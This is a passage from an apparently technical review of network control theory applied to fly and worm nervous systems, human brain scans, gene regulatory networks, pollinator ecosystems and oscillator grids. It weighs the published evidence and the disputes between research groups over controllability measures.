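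The same test with three sources gives some evidence about hubs. The fly still found 2.5 sources on average after a random 20% of its neurons were removed. It found none after losing the 1% with the most synapses, but its legs had almost stopped moving, so the result is weak evidence about navigation.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied leg rhythm in models of two nerve cords, each with about 10,000 neurons. They compared each model with 30 rewired versions that kept different amounts of the original structure. Rhythm was a poor test of the wiring, since 9 of the 30 rewired networks for the first nerve cord, and 14 of the 30 for the second, were at least as rhythmic as the model with the real wiring.

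Coordination between opposing muscles did depend on the real wiring. Guan and colleagues scored this coordination, with 1 meaning that the muscles that bend and straighten each joint alternate perfectly. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. In both real networks, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group, often through an intermediate neuron. None of the rewired networks had this pattern.

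To test whether this pattern mattered, Guan and colleagues moved about a quarter of the input to the motor neurons from one muscle group to its opponent. The total excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received typically changed by only 2–4%, but the scores fell below zero, meaning that opposing muscles now tended to pull at the same time. When they instead shuffled inputs within each muscle group, the first nerve cord kept 89% of its score and the second kept 78%. The first nerve cord met all the criteria they had set in advance. The second changed in the same direction but missed some of the criteria, partly because too many of its motor neurons stopped oscillating.

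## Testing control energy on the human brain

Nobody has mapped the human brain neuron by neuron, as biologists have done for the worm and the fly. Researchers instead use diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace likely fibre routes, or streamlines, between distant parts of the brain. In the resulting network, each node is a brain region with many millions of neurons, and the strength of the link between two regions depends on the number of streamlines connecting them. The scans don't show which way signals travel, so every link has the same strength in both directions.

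In *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015), Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues scanned eight healthy adults three times each and divided each brain into 234 regions. They used the streamline network as the matrix $A$ in the standard linear model, scaling it down so that activity always dies away. In this model, they applied an input to one region at a time.

Gu and colleagues first tested whether a single region can control the whole brain. The worst-case control energy is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian. This eigenvalue was always positive, so one region is enough in theory, but it averaged only $2.5\times10^{-23}$. They concluded that in practice the brain is extremely hard to control from one region.

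They also scored every region by average controllability, modal controllability and boundary controllability, which picks out regions that lie between clusters of the network. They compared these scores with the total strength of each region's links, then repeated the comparison with a second group of people and with macaques:

| Network | Average controllability and total link strength | Modal controllability and total link strength | Boundary controllability and total link strength |
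|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people, 234 regions | 0.91 | −0.99 | 0.13 |
| 85 people, 234 regions | 0.88 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Macaque, 95 regions | 0.90 | −0.99 | −0.19 |

Gu and colleagues took high average controllability to mean that a region can move the brain into many easily reached states, and high modal controllability to mean that it can move the brain into states that are hard to reach. They counted how many of the 30 highest-scoring regions on each measure belonged to each of eight known brain systems, correcting for the systems' sizes. The default mode system, which is active at rest, had 30% of the top regions for average controllability. Two systems involved in deliberate mental control had 32% of the top regions for modal controllability, and two attention systems had 34% for boundary controllability.

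An even spread would give one system about 12.5% and two systems about 25%, so the last two results are only modestly above chance. The link to thinking also rests on an analogy between control energy and mental effort, and the study included no stimulation and no measure of effort.

### A very small eigenvalue

*Warnings and caveats in brain controllability* (Tu, Rocha and colleagues, 2018) repeated the calculation on four other sets of human brain networks, with 66 to 264 regions each. The smallest eigenvalues were slightly negative (about $-9\times10^{-17}$ in one set). Since these values were statistically indistinguishable from zero, Tu and colleagues concluded that the calculation can't show whether one region controls the brain. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they also wrote that even if the eigenvalue reported by Gu and colleagues were right, control would take an energy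 of about $10^{23}$.

Three of the original authors, Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett, replied in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2019). They pointed out that a Gramian can never have a negative eigenvalue, so the negative values had to be numerical errors. A computer's failure to distinguish an eigenvalue from zero is not evidence that it is zero. They also had a proof that avoids the Gramian. Lin's theorem assumes that every link strength can vary independently, which isn't true when both directions of a link must have the same strength. In separate work with Menara, they had extended structural controllability to such symmetric networks, and they reported that each region on its own could control the brain networks they examined, for almost any choice of link strengths.

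In *Brain controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) accepted that this method is potentially suitable, but objected that nobody had applied it systematically to all the regions and datasets in question, and that it doesn't measure how strongly a region can control the rest. They also argued that Gu and colleagues must have had negative eigenvalues too, because the reported standard deviation, $4.8\times10^{-23}$, is larger than the mean. That doesn't follow, because positive numbers can have a standard deviation larger than their mean if a few are much larger than the rest.

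Pasqualetti and colleagues have the better argument about whether one region is enough in theory. But the smallest eigenvalue that Gu and colleagues reported isn't reliable either. The largest eigenvalue was at least 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic produces errors of around $10^{-16}$, about four million times larger than the smallest eigenvalue they reported. Gu and colleagues also found that its rough size was reproducible from one scan to the next, but its exact value wasn't.

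The energy is almost certainly enormous in any case. For a symmetric network of 234 regions whose largest eigenvalue is 0.9, the lower bound from the section on control energy is about $4\times10^{20}$ for a single control region. Both sides agree that control from one region is practically impossible. Suweis and colleagues note that an input that large would also push the brain far outside the range where a linear model could be accurate.

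The two sides also argued about the worm. Tu and colleagues used maximum matching on two worms with about 200 mapped neurons each and found that full control takes 18 drivers in one and 21 in the other. They thought a human brain was unlikely to need only one. Pasqualetti and colleagues replied that simpler networks need more drivers, since a network without links needs an input at every node, while a fully linked one needs a single input. Suweis and colleagues answered that the worm and human networks have almost the same density, with about 7% and 8% of all possible links.

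A simpler explanation for the human brain's low driver count is that the human networks have only two-way links. A two-way link matches both of its nodes at once, so a network made of such links can easily have a perfect matching. Real nerve fibres have a direction, but the scanner can't detect it, and the low count may partly reflect this limitation.

### How many regions practical control takes

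Tu and colleagues also calculated how many regions are needed to keep the worst-case energy at or below $10^{10}$. They found that this takes 30% of the 66 regions in the smallest dataset and 41–47% of the 110 regions in another. The 2017 version, which didn't state this energy limit, gave 26–28% for the same 110 regions and 16–25% for the other datasets.

Pasqualetti and colleagues objected that the limit of $10^{10}$ is arbitrary, as Tu and colleagues had already said themselves. A different limit would give a different percentage. The conclusion that control requires a substantial share of the regions depends less on the limit, because the energy grows exponentially with network size when the number of inputs stays fixed.

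The choice of which regions received the inputs hardly mattered. In the 110-region dataset, Tu and colleagues added regions in random order and in order of centrality, using four measures of centrality and starting from either the most or the least central region. Every ordering required between 46 and 52 regions. Sun and Motter had likewise found that choosing nodes by their number of links made almost no difference in random networks. These results are about setting the state of every region, which is far more than most treatments would require.

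### Comparing brains with randomised networks

The second part of the dispute was whether the controllability scores reflect anything special about the brain. Gu and colleagues had not compared their networks with null models. Tu and colleagues did so by randomly rewiring each brain network while keeping the same set of link strengths. They ranked the regions by total link strength and by average controllability, and fitted a line through the ranks. The slopes were between 0.76 and 0.96 for the four real datasets and between 0.83 and 0.92 for the rewired ones. The results for modal controllability were similar, but with negative slopes.

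Tu and colleagues also tested the claim about brain systems, using the 66-region dataset and randomised networks that kept each region's number of links. The top 20 regions for average controllability were spread similarly over the systems in the real and randomised networks, with a correlation of 0.76. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose to count 20 regions after that number gave the highest correlation. They also found that the roles assigned to the systems changed with the number of regions counted, which is a problem for the original claim too.

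Pasqualetti and colleagues responded with their own comparison. They took 30 brain networks with 128 regions each and 100 networks from each of eight random models, and gave them all link strengths drawn from a distribution typical of brain scans. When they plotted the three controllability scores together, the brain networks grouped together, far from the random networks.

Suweis and colleagues traced the disagreement to the link strengths. They had reused the real strengths in their null models, while Pasqualetti and colleagues had drawn new ones. To show that this matters, they generated three types of random network with 100 nodes each. The controllability scores distinguished the three types with one distribution of strengths but not with another. However, they normalised the strengths in only one case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution. It still shows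 that choices about link strengths can create or remove a difference between networks.

Some of this follows from the formula for modal controllability in a symmetric network, 1 minus the sum of a node's squared link strengths. Averaged over all $N$ regions, the score is

$$\bar\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,k} a_{ik}^2.$$

Rewiring a network moves the links but keeps their strengths, so this average can't change unless the normalisation changes. Drawing new strengths or using a different number of links can change it a lot. Each side's choice of null model therefore made its own result more likely, at least for modal controllability.

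### Two scores from one sum

Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, showed how little the two main scores add to a simple measure of connection strength. Rubinov calls the sum of a node's squared link strengths its "second degree". Modal controllability depends only on this number because the squared entries of all the eigenvectors at node $i$ add up to 1:

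$$\phi_i = \sum_j (1-\lambda_j^2)\,v_{ij}^2 = 1 - (A^2)_{ii} = 1 - \sum_k a_{ik}^2.$$

Average controllability depends on the same sum and on terms for longer paths. Scaling down the link strengths shrinks those terms faster than the sum, so a researcher can make average controllability match the second degree as closely as they like. In 360-region brain networks from 100 people, Rubinov found a correlation of 0.999 between the two.

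Squaring gives extra weight to strong links. Suppose one region has a single link of strength 0.4 and another has four links of strength 0.1. Both have a total strength of 0.4, but their sums of squares are 0.16 and 0.04, so their modal controllability is 0.84 and 0.96. Gu and colleagues compared the scores with total strength, which is why the correlations in their study are slightly below 1 in size.

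The two scores rank regions in nearly opposite orders, so the finding about brain systems mostly means that the default mode system has many strongly connected regions and the mental control systems have many weakly connected ones. That could be true and interesting, but showing it doesn't require control theory. Gu and colleagues had noted in their supplement that a positive correlation between average controllability and link strength is "mathematically expected". This relation holds for nearly any symmetric network with small link strengths, so the rewired networks had to show much the same one.

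Control theory can still be useful in a few cases. The terms for longer paths matter when activity dies away slowly. Rubinov's result also assumes that links are symmetric and never negative, which isn't true of a transformer. And a score for single nodes doesn't measure how much the effects of two control points overlap, or how much energy a particular change of state would take.

In *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks*, Karrer, Kim and colleagues (2019) compared the scores with the energy used for particular changes of state. The correlations were between −0.29 and −0.03 for average controllability, and between 0.23 and 0.45 for modal controllability, so control energy isn't just another version of connection strength. But every region received an input in these calculations, and each region's energy probably depended heavily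 on how much its own activity had to change.

### Tests with real stimulation

The most direct test is to stimulate a brain and check whether the model predicts the response. Karrer and colleagues cite Stiso and colleagues (2019) as evidence that it can. Stiso and colleagues used white-matter networks to predict how activity would change when patients with epilepsy received direct electrical stimulation. To keep the calculation numerically stable, they allowed large inputs at the stimulated regions and small random inputs everywhere else. This makes the method practical, but some of the calculated control then comes from regions that were not stimulated.

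Medaglia and colleagues (2018) used magnetic stimulation, which induces a current in the brain through the skull. They stimulated the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in choosing words, and related the region's controllability in each person to how that person's language performance responded to the stimulation. Suweis and colleagues questioned whether controllability could explain the result, because the controllability scores in that study were almost perfectly correlated with link strength. Crediting controllability would require showing that it still predicts the response after accounting for link strength.

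A more recent study concerns electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through an anaesthetised patient's brain to cause a brief seizure. *Towards a network control theory of electroconvulsive therapy response* (2023) examined about 50 patients, using brain scans from before the treatment:

| Whole-brain score before treatment | Outcome | Effect size (partial η²) | Reported p-value |
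|---|---|---|---|
| Lower modal controllability | Better response to treatment | 0.156 | 0.004 |
| Higher average controllability | Better response to treatment | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Lower modal controllability | Higher index of seizure quality | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Higher average controllability | Higher index of seizure quality | 0.042 | 0.098 |

The first effect means that modal controllability accounted for about 16% of the variation in response that the other variables left unexplained. That would be useful if it were replicated in other patients. The p-values appear to be one-sided, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect. With two-sided tests, the p-values in the second and third rows would be about 0.06 and 0.08, and only the first row's would stay below 0.05.

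If the study used the usual definition of modal controllability, a patient's score may also just reflect the general strength and distribution of links in the scaled network and have nothing to do with steering. Since the current in this therapy spreads through much of the brain, the study can't show which regions are good places to intervene.

These three studies tested whether the theory can predict a response to stimulation. That is a useful but weaker test than comparing a site chosen for its controllability with one chosen another way, which none of them did. *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (2024) describes "limited success" in using the framework directly to predict the results of stimulation experiments, and notes that researchers have mostly used it to add new scores to their analyses of brain wiring. Tu and colleagues also cite experiments in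 which magnetic stimulation of a single region hardly changed the patterns of connected activity across the brain.

One response is to aim for less control. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2025) argues that scores based on worst-case energy have little practical value when there are far fewer drivers than nodes to control. It proposes low-dimensional control, which targets a few broad activity patterns instead of every region separately. This is a form of output control and is much closer to what a doctor would want.

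### Learning in macaques

Other studies calculate control energy from recorded brain activity and check whether it correlates with behaviour. *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics in naive macaque monkeys* (Brynildsen, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from two monkeys learning a visual search task. In each trial, a monkey saw nine dots, one of which became the rewarded target at an unpredictable moment. The trial ended when the monkey looked at that dot. Over many sessions, both monkeys developed habitual patterns for scanning the dots.

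About 100 electrodes recorded activity from the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits, and from parts of the cortex. The researchers had no map of the connections between recording sites, so they estimated each connection from how well activity at one site predicted later activity at the other. They treated the firing rates in each trial as a state and calculated the minimum energy needed to move from one trial's state to the next trial's.

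| | Monkey G | Monkey Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions recorded | 60 | 180 |
| Variation in energy explained by a decline over sessions | 30% | 13% |
| Correlation of energy with similarity of successive scanning patterns | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| Correlation of energy with complexity of the patterns | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Correlation of energy with variety of patterns in a session | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.32 |

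Brynildsen and colleagues expected habits to require less mental effort and therefore less control energy, and most of the results fit. The energy for a given pair of scanning patterns was also lower in late sessions than in early ones. The researchers simulated activity from the eye movements alone to check whether the neurons were only responding to the direction of the monkey's gaze. In the simulations, the energy didn't fall significantly over the sessions in either monkey.

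But the result may depend more on how similar the brain states are than on the network. Karrer and colleagues found that control energy rises with the distance between the starting state and the target. If a monkey repeats the same eye movements, its brain activity probably changes less from trial to trial, and the calculated energy falls. Permutation tests suggested that the estimated links contributed to most of the correlations, but Brynildsen and colleagues had to remove most of the links before the correlations with behaviour stopped being significant.

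The study also provides little evidence about small control sets, because the calculation applied an input at every recording site. Nobody changed the control energy to test whether learning would change too.

### Comparisons between people

Pasqualetti and colleagues cite a study of 882 people in which controllability varied with age and cognitive ability, and another in which it differed after a mild brain injury. Karrer and colleagues cite comparisons involving bipolar disorder and epilepsy. Such differences could help identify patients, even if they show nothing about control. But a disease that weakens the white matter would change the controllability scores simply by changing the link strengths. Suweis and colleagues therefore recommend including simpler network measures in the same analysis, to isolate what controllability adds.

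Relationships found across brain regions also may not hold across people. In Karrer and colleagues' data, average and modal controllability correlated at −0.87 across regions, as expected from their definitions. Across the ten people in the study, the correlation was 0.5, which wasn't statistically significant. A difference in average controllability between two regions therefore doesn't indicate how two patients' whole-brain scores will compare.

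### Choosing the settings of the model

Karrer and colleagues used detailed scans of ten young adults' brains, each divided into 233 regions, to test how much the results depend on the researcher's choices. The first choice is whether to model time in steps or continuously. For average and modal controllability, the two versions gave nearly the same results, with correlations of at least 0.99 across regions. For minimum energy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33 when there was little time to reach the target. Karrer and colleagues recommend trying both versions unless there is a clear reason to prefer one.

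The time allowed for control can matter even more. The correlation between the regions' energies at short and long durations was as low as −0.71, so the regions that needed the most energy at one duration tended to need the least at the other. Karrer and colleagues suggest that the inputs control each region almost independently over short durations, because activity has no time to spread along the links. Since the model's time units don't correspond to seconds, they advise repeating the analysis with several durations.

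Researchers must also choose how fast activity dies away. They often divide the link strengths by the largest eigenvalue plus a constant $c$, usually 1. With $c = 1$, a largest eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.5, and activity disappears quickly. A largest eigenvalue of 1,000 becomes 0.999, and activity lasts for hundreds of steps. Two people could then have different scores only because their scans produced different numbers of streamlines. Karrer and colleagues suggest setting $c$ to 1% of the largest eigenvalue, which gives every network a largest eigenvalue of about 0.99.

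Their last recommendation is about the size of the control set. They calculated the energy needed to switch from activity in the default mode system to activity in each of six other systems, using randomly chosen control regions. The numerical error was acceptably small only when at least 66 to 69 of the 233 regions (about 28–30%) received inputs. With fewer regions, the calculated energy may be meaningless.

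Even a large control set can leave out regions that matter. With 150 randomly chosen regions, the simulated brain often took a long path through distant states to its target, as Sun and Motter's work predicts. A few randomly chosen targets required huge amounts of energy, and all of them involved activating two weakly connected limbic regions outside the control set.

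## Controlling nonlinear biological and engineered networks

In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells into stem cells by adding four genes. In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási published a matching method that seemed to imply this was nearly impossible, because by its count about 80% of the nodes in a gene network needed their own input. Müller and Schuppert objected in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* (2011) that real cells need far fewer inputs. One experiment they cite used a single gene, Oct4, to turn adult neural stem cells into cells that can form any tissue.

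*Liu et al. reply* (2011) treats reprogramming as an exception to the group's 80% figure. The two results concern different tasks, so they don't really conflict. Fully controlling 100 genes that are each on or off would mean being able to produce any of about $10^{30}$ patterns. A biologist reprogramming a cell wants only the few patterns that cells settle into by themselves. Crespo and colleagues (2013) describe reprogramming as a transition between such patterns, called attractors, and cite experiments in which a few key genes were enough to cause such a transition.

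Attractors are also easier targets because they are stable, so a network that reaches one stays there after the intervention ends. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011) point out in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* that keeping a network at an arbitrary state generally means controlling every node directly.

The number of nodes that must be forced to control a network seems to depend more on its number of attractors than on its number of genes. Borriello and Daniels (2021) analysed 49 published models of biological networks and found that the average number of nodes they had to force grew with the logarithm of the number of attractors. ASU News' *Is genetic reprogramming a game of "Guess Who?"* (2021) compares this to the children's game, in which each yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining characters, so ten questions can identify one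 character out of about a thousand. Similarly, holding a gene on rules out every attractor in which it is off. The comparison is imperfect because forcing a gene can also change which attractors exist.

### Feedback vertex sets

Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues found a way to choose such nodes from the wiring alone, even when the dynamics are nonlinear. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, extended it to networks with source nodes, which have no incoming links. The procedure has four steps:

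1. List the source nodes.
2. Find a small set of other nodes whose removal would break every loop. This is the feedback vertex set.
3. Choose an attractor, and record the values that all these nodes have in it. If the attractor is a cycle, record how the values change over time.
4. Hold the nodes at those values until the rest of the network settles.

Finding the smallest feedback vertex set is NP-hard, but fast algorithms come close.

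Suppose two genes suppress each other, and their activities $x$ and $y$ obey

$$\dot{x} = \frac{2.5}{1+y^2} - x, \qquad \dot{y} = \frac{2.5}{1+x^2} - y.$$

This system has two stable states, $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$. The only loop runs from $x$ to $y$ and back, so holding either gene fixed breaks it. To move the system from $(2,\,0.5)$ to $(0.5,\,2)$, an experimenter holds $x$ at 0.5. Then $y$ rises to $2.5/(1+0.25) = 2$. The experimenter can now release $x$, which stays at 0.5 because $2.5/(1+4) = 0.5$.

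Suppose we add 100 genes that $y$ activates and that regulate nothing. Maximum matching then gives 100 driver nodes for the 102 genes, because only $x$ and $y$ have outgoing links and each can be matched to only one target. The feedback vertex set is still a single gene, and the 100 added genes settle once $y$ does.

The method works because breaking every loop leaves a network in which influence runs in only one direction. The remaining nodes can then settle one after another, each depending only on held nodes and nodes that have already settled. Each node ends up at its value in the attractor because its inputs are the same as in the attractor. The proof assumes that every node's activity decays, so that its starting value eventually stops mattering. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved that the method works for any equations of this type that fit the wiring diagram, and that any set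 that leaves a loop unbroken fails for some of them.

Zañudo and colleagues applied the method to many of the networks that Liu, Slotine and Barabási had studied:

| Network | Driver nodes for full control | Nodes to hold for attractor control | Source nodes among those held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 67.7% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Little Rock food web | 54.1% | 10.9% | 0.5% |
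| *E. coli* metabolism | 38.2% | 16.1% | 2.3% |
| Texas power grid | 32.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Electronic circuit (s838) | 23.2% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 16.5% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Slashdot trust network | 4.5% | 99.8% | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 1.3% | 87.0% | 1.3% |

All percentages are shares of the whole network. For yeast, the method gives about 40 genes out of 4,441, which is much more consistent with reprogramming experiments. Zañudo and colleagues conclude that gene networks, metabolic networks and food webs are easier to control than social networks, the opposite of the ranking based on driver counts. The difference comes mainly from loops. A loop in a social network makes full control easier because its members can all be matched to one another, but attractor control requires holding at least one of them.

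The Slashdot figure is probably an artefact. A node that links to itself forms a loop, so it must always be in the set, and the data seem to include such links for nearly every user. When Zañudo and colleagues shuffled the links, the share of nodes that had to be held fell to 33%.

Node degrees alone also predict the size of the set poorly. In a network of mobile-phone calls, the set contained 46.8% of the nodes. After shuffling the links while keeping every node's degree, it contained 18.4%. When the shuffling also kept the loops of four links or fewer, it contained 46.8% again.

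Controlling a network without loops only requires setting the values of its source nodes. A single pass through a transformer has no loops, and its source nodes are the input tokens. The method therefore doesn't favor any internal neuron over another as a control point, and the only intervention it suggests is changing the prompt. Generating text creates loops, because each new token becomes part of the next input. But all these loops pass through the tokens, so breaking them this way means choosing the tokens, which amounts to writing the text oneself.

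### Tests in embryos

Zañudo and colleagues tested the method on two models of the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments. One model uses continuous activity levels and the other treats each gene or protein as on or off. The method gave 52 nodes to hold in the continuous model and 14 in the on-off model. In simulations from 100 random starting states, holding these nodes brought each model to the normal pattern.

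Smaller sets also worked, with 16 nodes in the continuous model and 12 in the on-off one. A feedback vertex set has to work for every possible set of equations, so it can be much larger than the actual equations require. Zañudo and colleagues cite a model of the mammalian body clock in which holding five of the seven nodes in the feedback vertex set was enough.

Biologists have also tried the method on living sea-squirt embryos. According to *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes*, the gene network that determines what each cell becomes has 92 factors and 328 interactions, and the larva has seven types of tissue. In *Controlling Cell Fate Specification System by Key Genes Determined from Network Structure* (2018), Kobayashi and colleagues tried to reproduce these types by manipulating only the feedback vertex set. *NETISCE*, a paper about software for finding such interventions,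 reports that seven combinations of changes to a set of six control nodes (five genes and one signalling pathway) produced the seven tissue types in experiments.

This is some of the best evidence that wiring alone can identify useful control points. *Using linkage logic theory to control dynamics of a gene regulatory network* (2021) explains that biologists rarely know the equations for gene regulation, because a gene's activity usually depends on several factors in complicated ways. The experimenters still needed a good wiring diagram, which came from disabling regulatory genes throughout the genome and recording the effects. They also had natural cell types as targets.

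### The same wiring with different rules

Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested how often structural controllability gives the right answer in Boolean networks, where every node is either on or off. Each node has a rule that determines its next value from its inputs, so many networks can share one wiring diagram. In small networks, a computer can check every state and every intervention.

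In one three-node diagram, node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, and node 2 also feeds node 3. The diagram allows 64 combinations of rules, each defining a different network. According to structural controllability, node 1 is the only driver needed, but flipping it gave full control in only 8 of the 64 networks. The test is a little unfair because some rules don't depend on their inputs, but node 1 gave full control in only 4 of the 20 networks where every link had an effect.

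Suppose node 2 copies node 1, and node 3 switches on only if nodes 1 and 2 were both on one step earlier. If node 2 is off, node 1 was off one step earlier, so node 3 must be off too. No sequence of flips at node 1 can therefore produce a state with node 2 off and node 3 on. If node 3 instead switches on when exactly one of nodes 1 and 2 was on, every state is reachable.

Moving between attractors was easier than full control, but structural controllability was still unreliable. Gates and Rocha examined 4,096 networks in which three nodes form a loop and each node also has a link to itself. Structural controllability predicts that any one node is enough to control such a network. A single node failed to give full control in 77% of the networks and control between all attractors in 36%. Many of these networks have only one attractor, which makes attractor control trivial. Among the others,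 attractor control failed in 65%.

Similar problems appeared in published models of real cells. In a 12-variable model of cell division in yeast, structural controllability gives one driver, cell size. Changing cell size alone could move the model to only about 2% of its states and 19% of its attractors, on average. Three sets of four variables could each move the model between all its attractors, but neither structural controllability nor another wiring-based method identified them.

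In a 17-variable model of a fly cell, three external signals were enough to move the model between all its attractors. Structural controllability gave four sets of four drivers, each containing these three signals and one unnecessary variable, which is close to the right answer for attractors. But the method is meant to provide full control, and the best of its four sets reached only 7% of the states, while a different set of four variables reached 12%.

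Gates and Rocha attribute much of the mismatch to rules in which some inputs sometimes or always make no difference. For example, if either of two genes can switch on a third, the third doesn't respond to one of them when the other is already active. When they gave the yeast wiring new rules without this redundancy, three variables were enough to fully control every network they sampled, and two were enough for many. The original model needs four just to move between attractors.

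Continuous systems can fail in a similar way. Sun and colleagues were responding to a claim that a single driver could control any nonlinear network with two-way links, as long as each node has only one state variable. They gave a counterexample with two nodes and an input at node 1. With one choice of constants, node 2 obeys

$$\dot{x}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2.$$

Squares are never negative, so no input at node 1 can lower $x_2$. Yet a linear model fitted at almost any state passes Kalman's test. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Towlson and colleagues used to defend their linear model of the worm, because that guarantee applies around a course of activity that the system actually follows. The claim in the counterexample treats a moving system as if it were at rest.

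### Rescuing a collapsed ecosystem

Jiang and Lai (2019) compared driver nodes with the nodes that matter in nonlinear models of real networks. Most of their examples are networks of plants and pollinating insects, in which each species benefits from its partners. If the strength of these benefits, $\gamma$, falls below a tipping point, every species' population collapses to near zero. Raising $\gamma$ alone doesn't bring the species back.

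In the model, the ecosystem can recover if someone keeps one pollinator species at a fixed level. Jiang and Lai tried each pollinator in turn. They held its abundance at 1.5, raised $\gamma$ slowly from zero, and recorded the value $\gamma_i$ at which the whole system recovered. A lower value means that the species is more useful for control, so they scored each one by

$$R_i = \frac{\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_i}{\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min}}.$$

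Scores range from 0 for the least useful species to 1 for the most useful. For comparison, they treated the same network as a linear system, generated 1,000 random minimum driver sets, and scored each species by the share of sets that included it.

A network from Tenerife has 38 pollinators, 11 plants and 106 links. Its pollinators differed greatly in their ability to rescue the system, but they appeared in driver sets about equally often. In other networks, well-connected species were best at rescuing the system, while poorly connected ones were most likely to be drivers. One network had about $10^{12}$ minimum driver sets, which generally excluded the species with the most links.

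The correlation between the two scores was negative in most of the 43 pollination networks and slightly positive in a few. Only one network had a strong positive correlation. It has just six pollinators, and every minimum driver set includes four of them.

Jiang and Lai ran a similar test on the yeast gene network. They took a subnetwork of 81 of its 4,441 genes, in which every gene has at least one incoming link. A minimum driver set for this subnetwork has 17 genes. They simulated a collapse in gene activity, then held one gene at a time at a high level. Four genes could not restore the network at all, even though each was in more than 80% of the minimum driver sets. Choosing control points by how often they appear in these sets would therefore have selected these ineffective genes.

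Much of this is expected, because nodes with many incoming links are rarely drivers, however much they influence other nodes. Links in a pollination network run both ways, so the species with the most partners also have the most incoming links. The results are strong evidence against using driver frequency to choose control points, but weaker evidence against linear models in general, because average controllability also comes from a linear model and favours well-connected nodes. Jiang and Lai's criticism of the worm study has the same problem, because Yan and colleagues didn't rank cells by driver frequency.

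Lai had earlier viewed linear theory more favourably. *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks* (2016), which Lai co-wrote, calls linear controllability "a reasonable compromise" because a general theory of nonlinear control was still too difficult.

### Power grids, circuits and oscillators

Engineers often have good equations for the networks they build, so they can test a control set by simulating the inputs. *Physical controllability of complex networks* (Wang and colleagues, 2017) did this for linear systems. The researchers found driver nodes by maximum matching, chose a starting state and a target, calculated the best inputs and ran the system. It reached the target within the required precision in some cases but not others, even though suitable inputs must exist in theory. The failures probably occur because computers can't calculate the inputs accurately when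 moving the system in some directions takes enormous energy, a problem Sun and Motter identified.

Choosing a better minimum set of input nodes can reduce the energy needed for control. As the ten-node chain showed, this energy can grow quickly with distance from an input. *Input node placement restricting the longest control chain* (2023) describes an algorithm that limits this distance while using as few input nodes as possible. In a chain and in a small real network, its placements required orders of magnitude less energy than the same number of inputs placed at random.

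In *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013) instead used nonlinear dynamics and attractors. They looked for a single change to the network's current state that would put it in the target's basin of attraction, the region from which it reaches the target by itself. This can work even when the network can't be moved directly to the target.

The two genes that suppress each other illustrate this. Suppose the system is at $(2,\,0.5)$, the target is $(0.5,\,2)$, and the only available drugs lower a gene's activity, so none can directly raise $y$ to 2. Every state in which $y$ is larger than $x$ leads to the target, so it is enough to lower $x$ briefly to 0.4, after which $y$ rises on its own. This intervention changes $x$ only once, whereas feedback vertex set control holds $x$ until $y$ has settled.

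Larger networks have basins with complicated boundaries, which take too much computation to map. An earlier version, *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations* (2011), reports that the method finds suitable changes without mapping these boundaries, and that the computation is manageable even for very large networks. The method also worked when only a small subset of the nodes could change. Cornelius and colleagues applied it to a power grid and to a signalling network that keeps cancerous immune cells alive.

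Other researchers have tried to make oscillators move in step, as the generators in a power grid must. Asikis, Böttcher and Antulov-Fantulin (2021), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Control of Dynamics on Graphs*, simulated 1,024 oscillators that obey

$$\dot{x}_i = \omega_i + K \sum_j A_{ij}\sin(x_j - x_i) + u_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of oscillator $i$ in its cycle, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, and $K$ is how strongly linked oscillators pull on each other. The usual solution is a form of pinning control, in which feedback steers some nodes towards the target and the links bring the others along. Asikis and colleagues instead trained a neural network to read the positions of all the oscillators and choose the inputs $u_i$.

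Across 100 starting states, the neural network achieved about 1% better synchrony than the standard feedback rule and used almost 86% less energy. Some of this saving may be due to how the two were compared, because Asikis and colleagues multiplied the standard rule's strength by 10,000 to make its synchrony comparable. The control set was also large, with about 70% of the oscillators receiving inputs.

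They also simulated an epidemic on a square grid of 1,024 communities. It began in one corner, and the aim was to keep infections low in the opposite corner by imposing measures such as quarantine at driver nodes:

| Control strategy | Peak share infected in the protected area | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 0 |
| Random strengths at the driver nodes | 21.0% | 4,689 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 6,358 |
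| Trained neural network | 7.8% | 8,357 |
| Constant measures at the driver nodes in the protected area | 6.8% | 14,063 |

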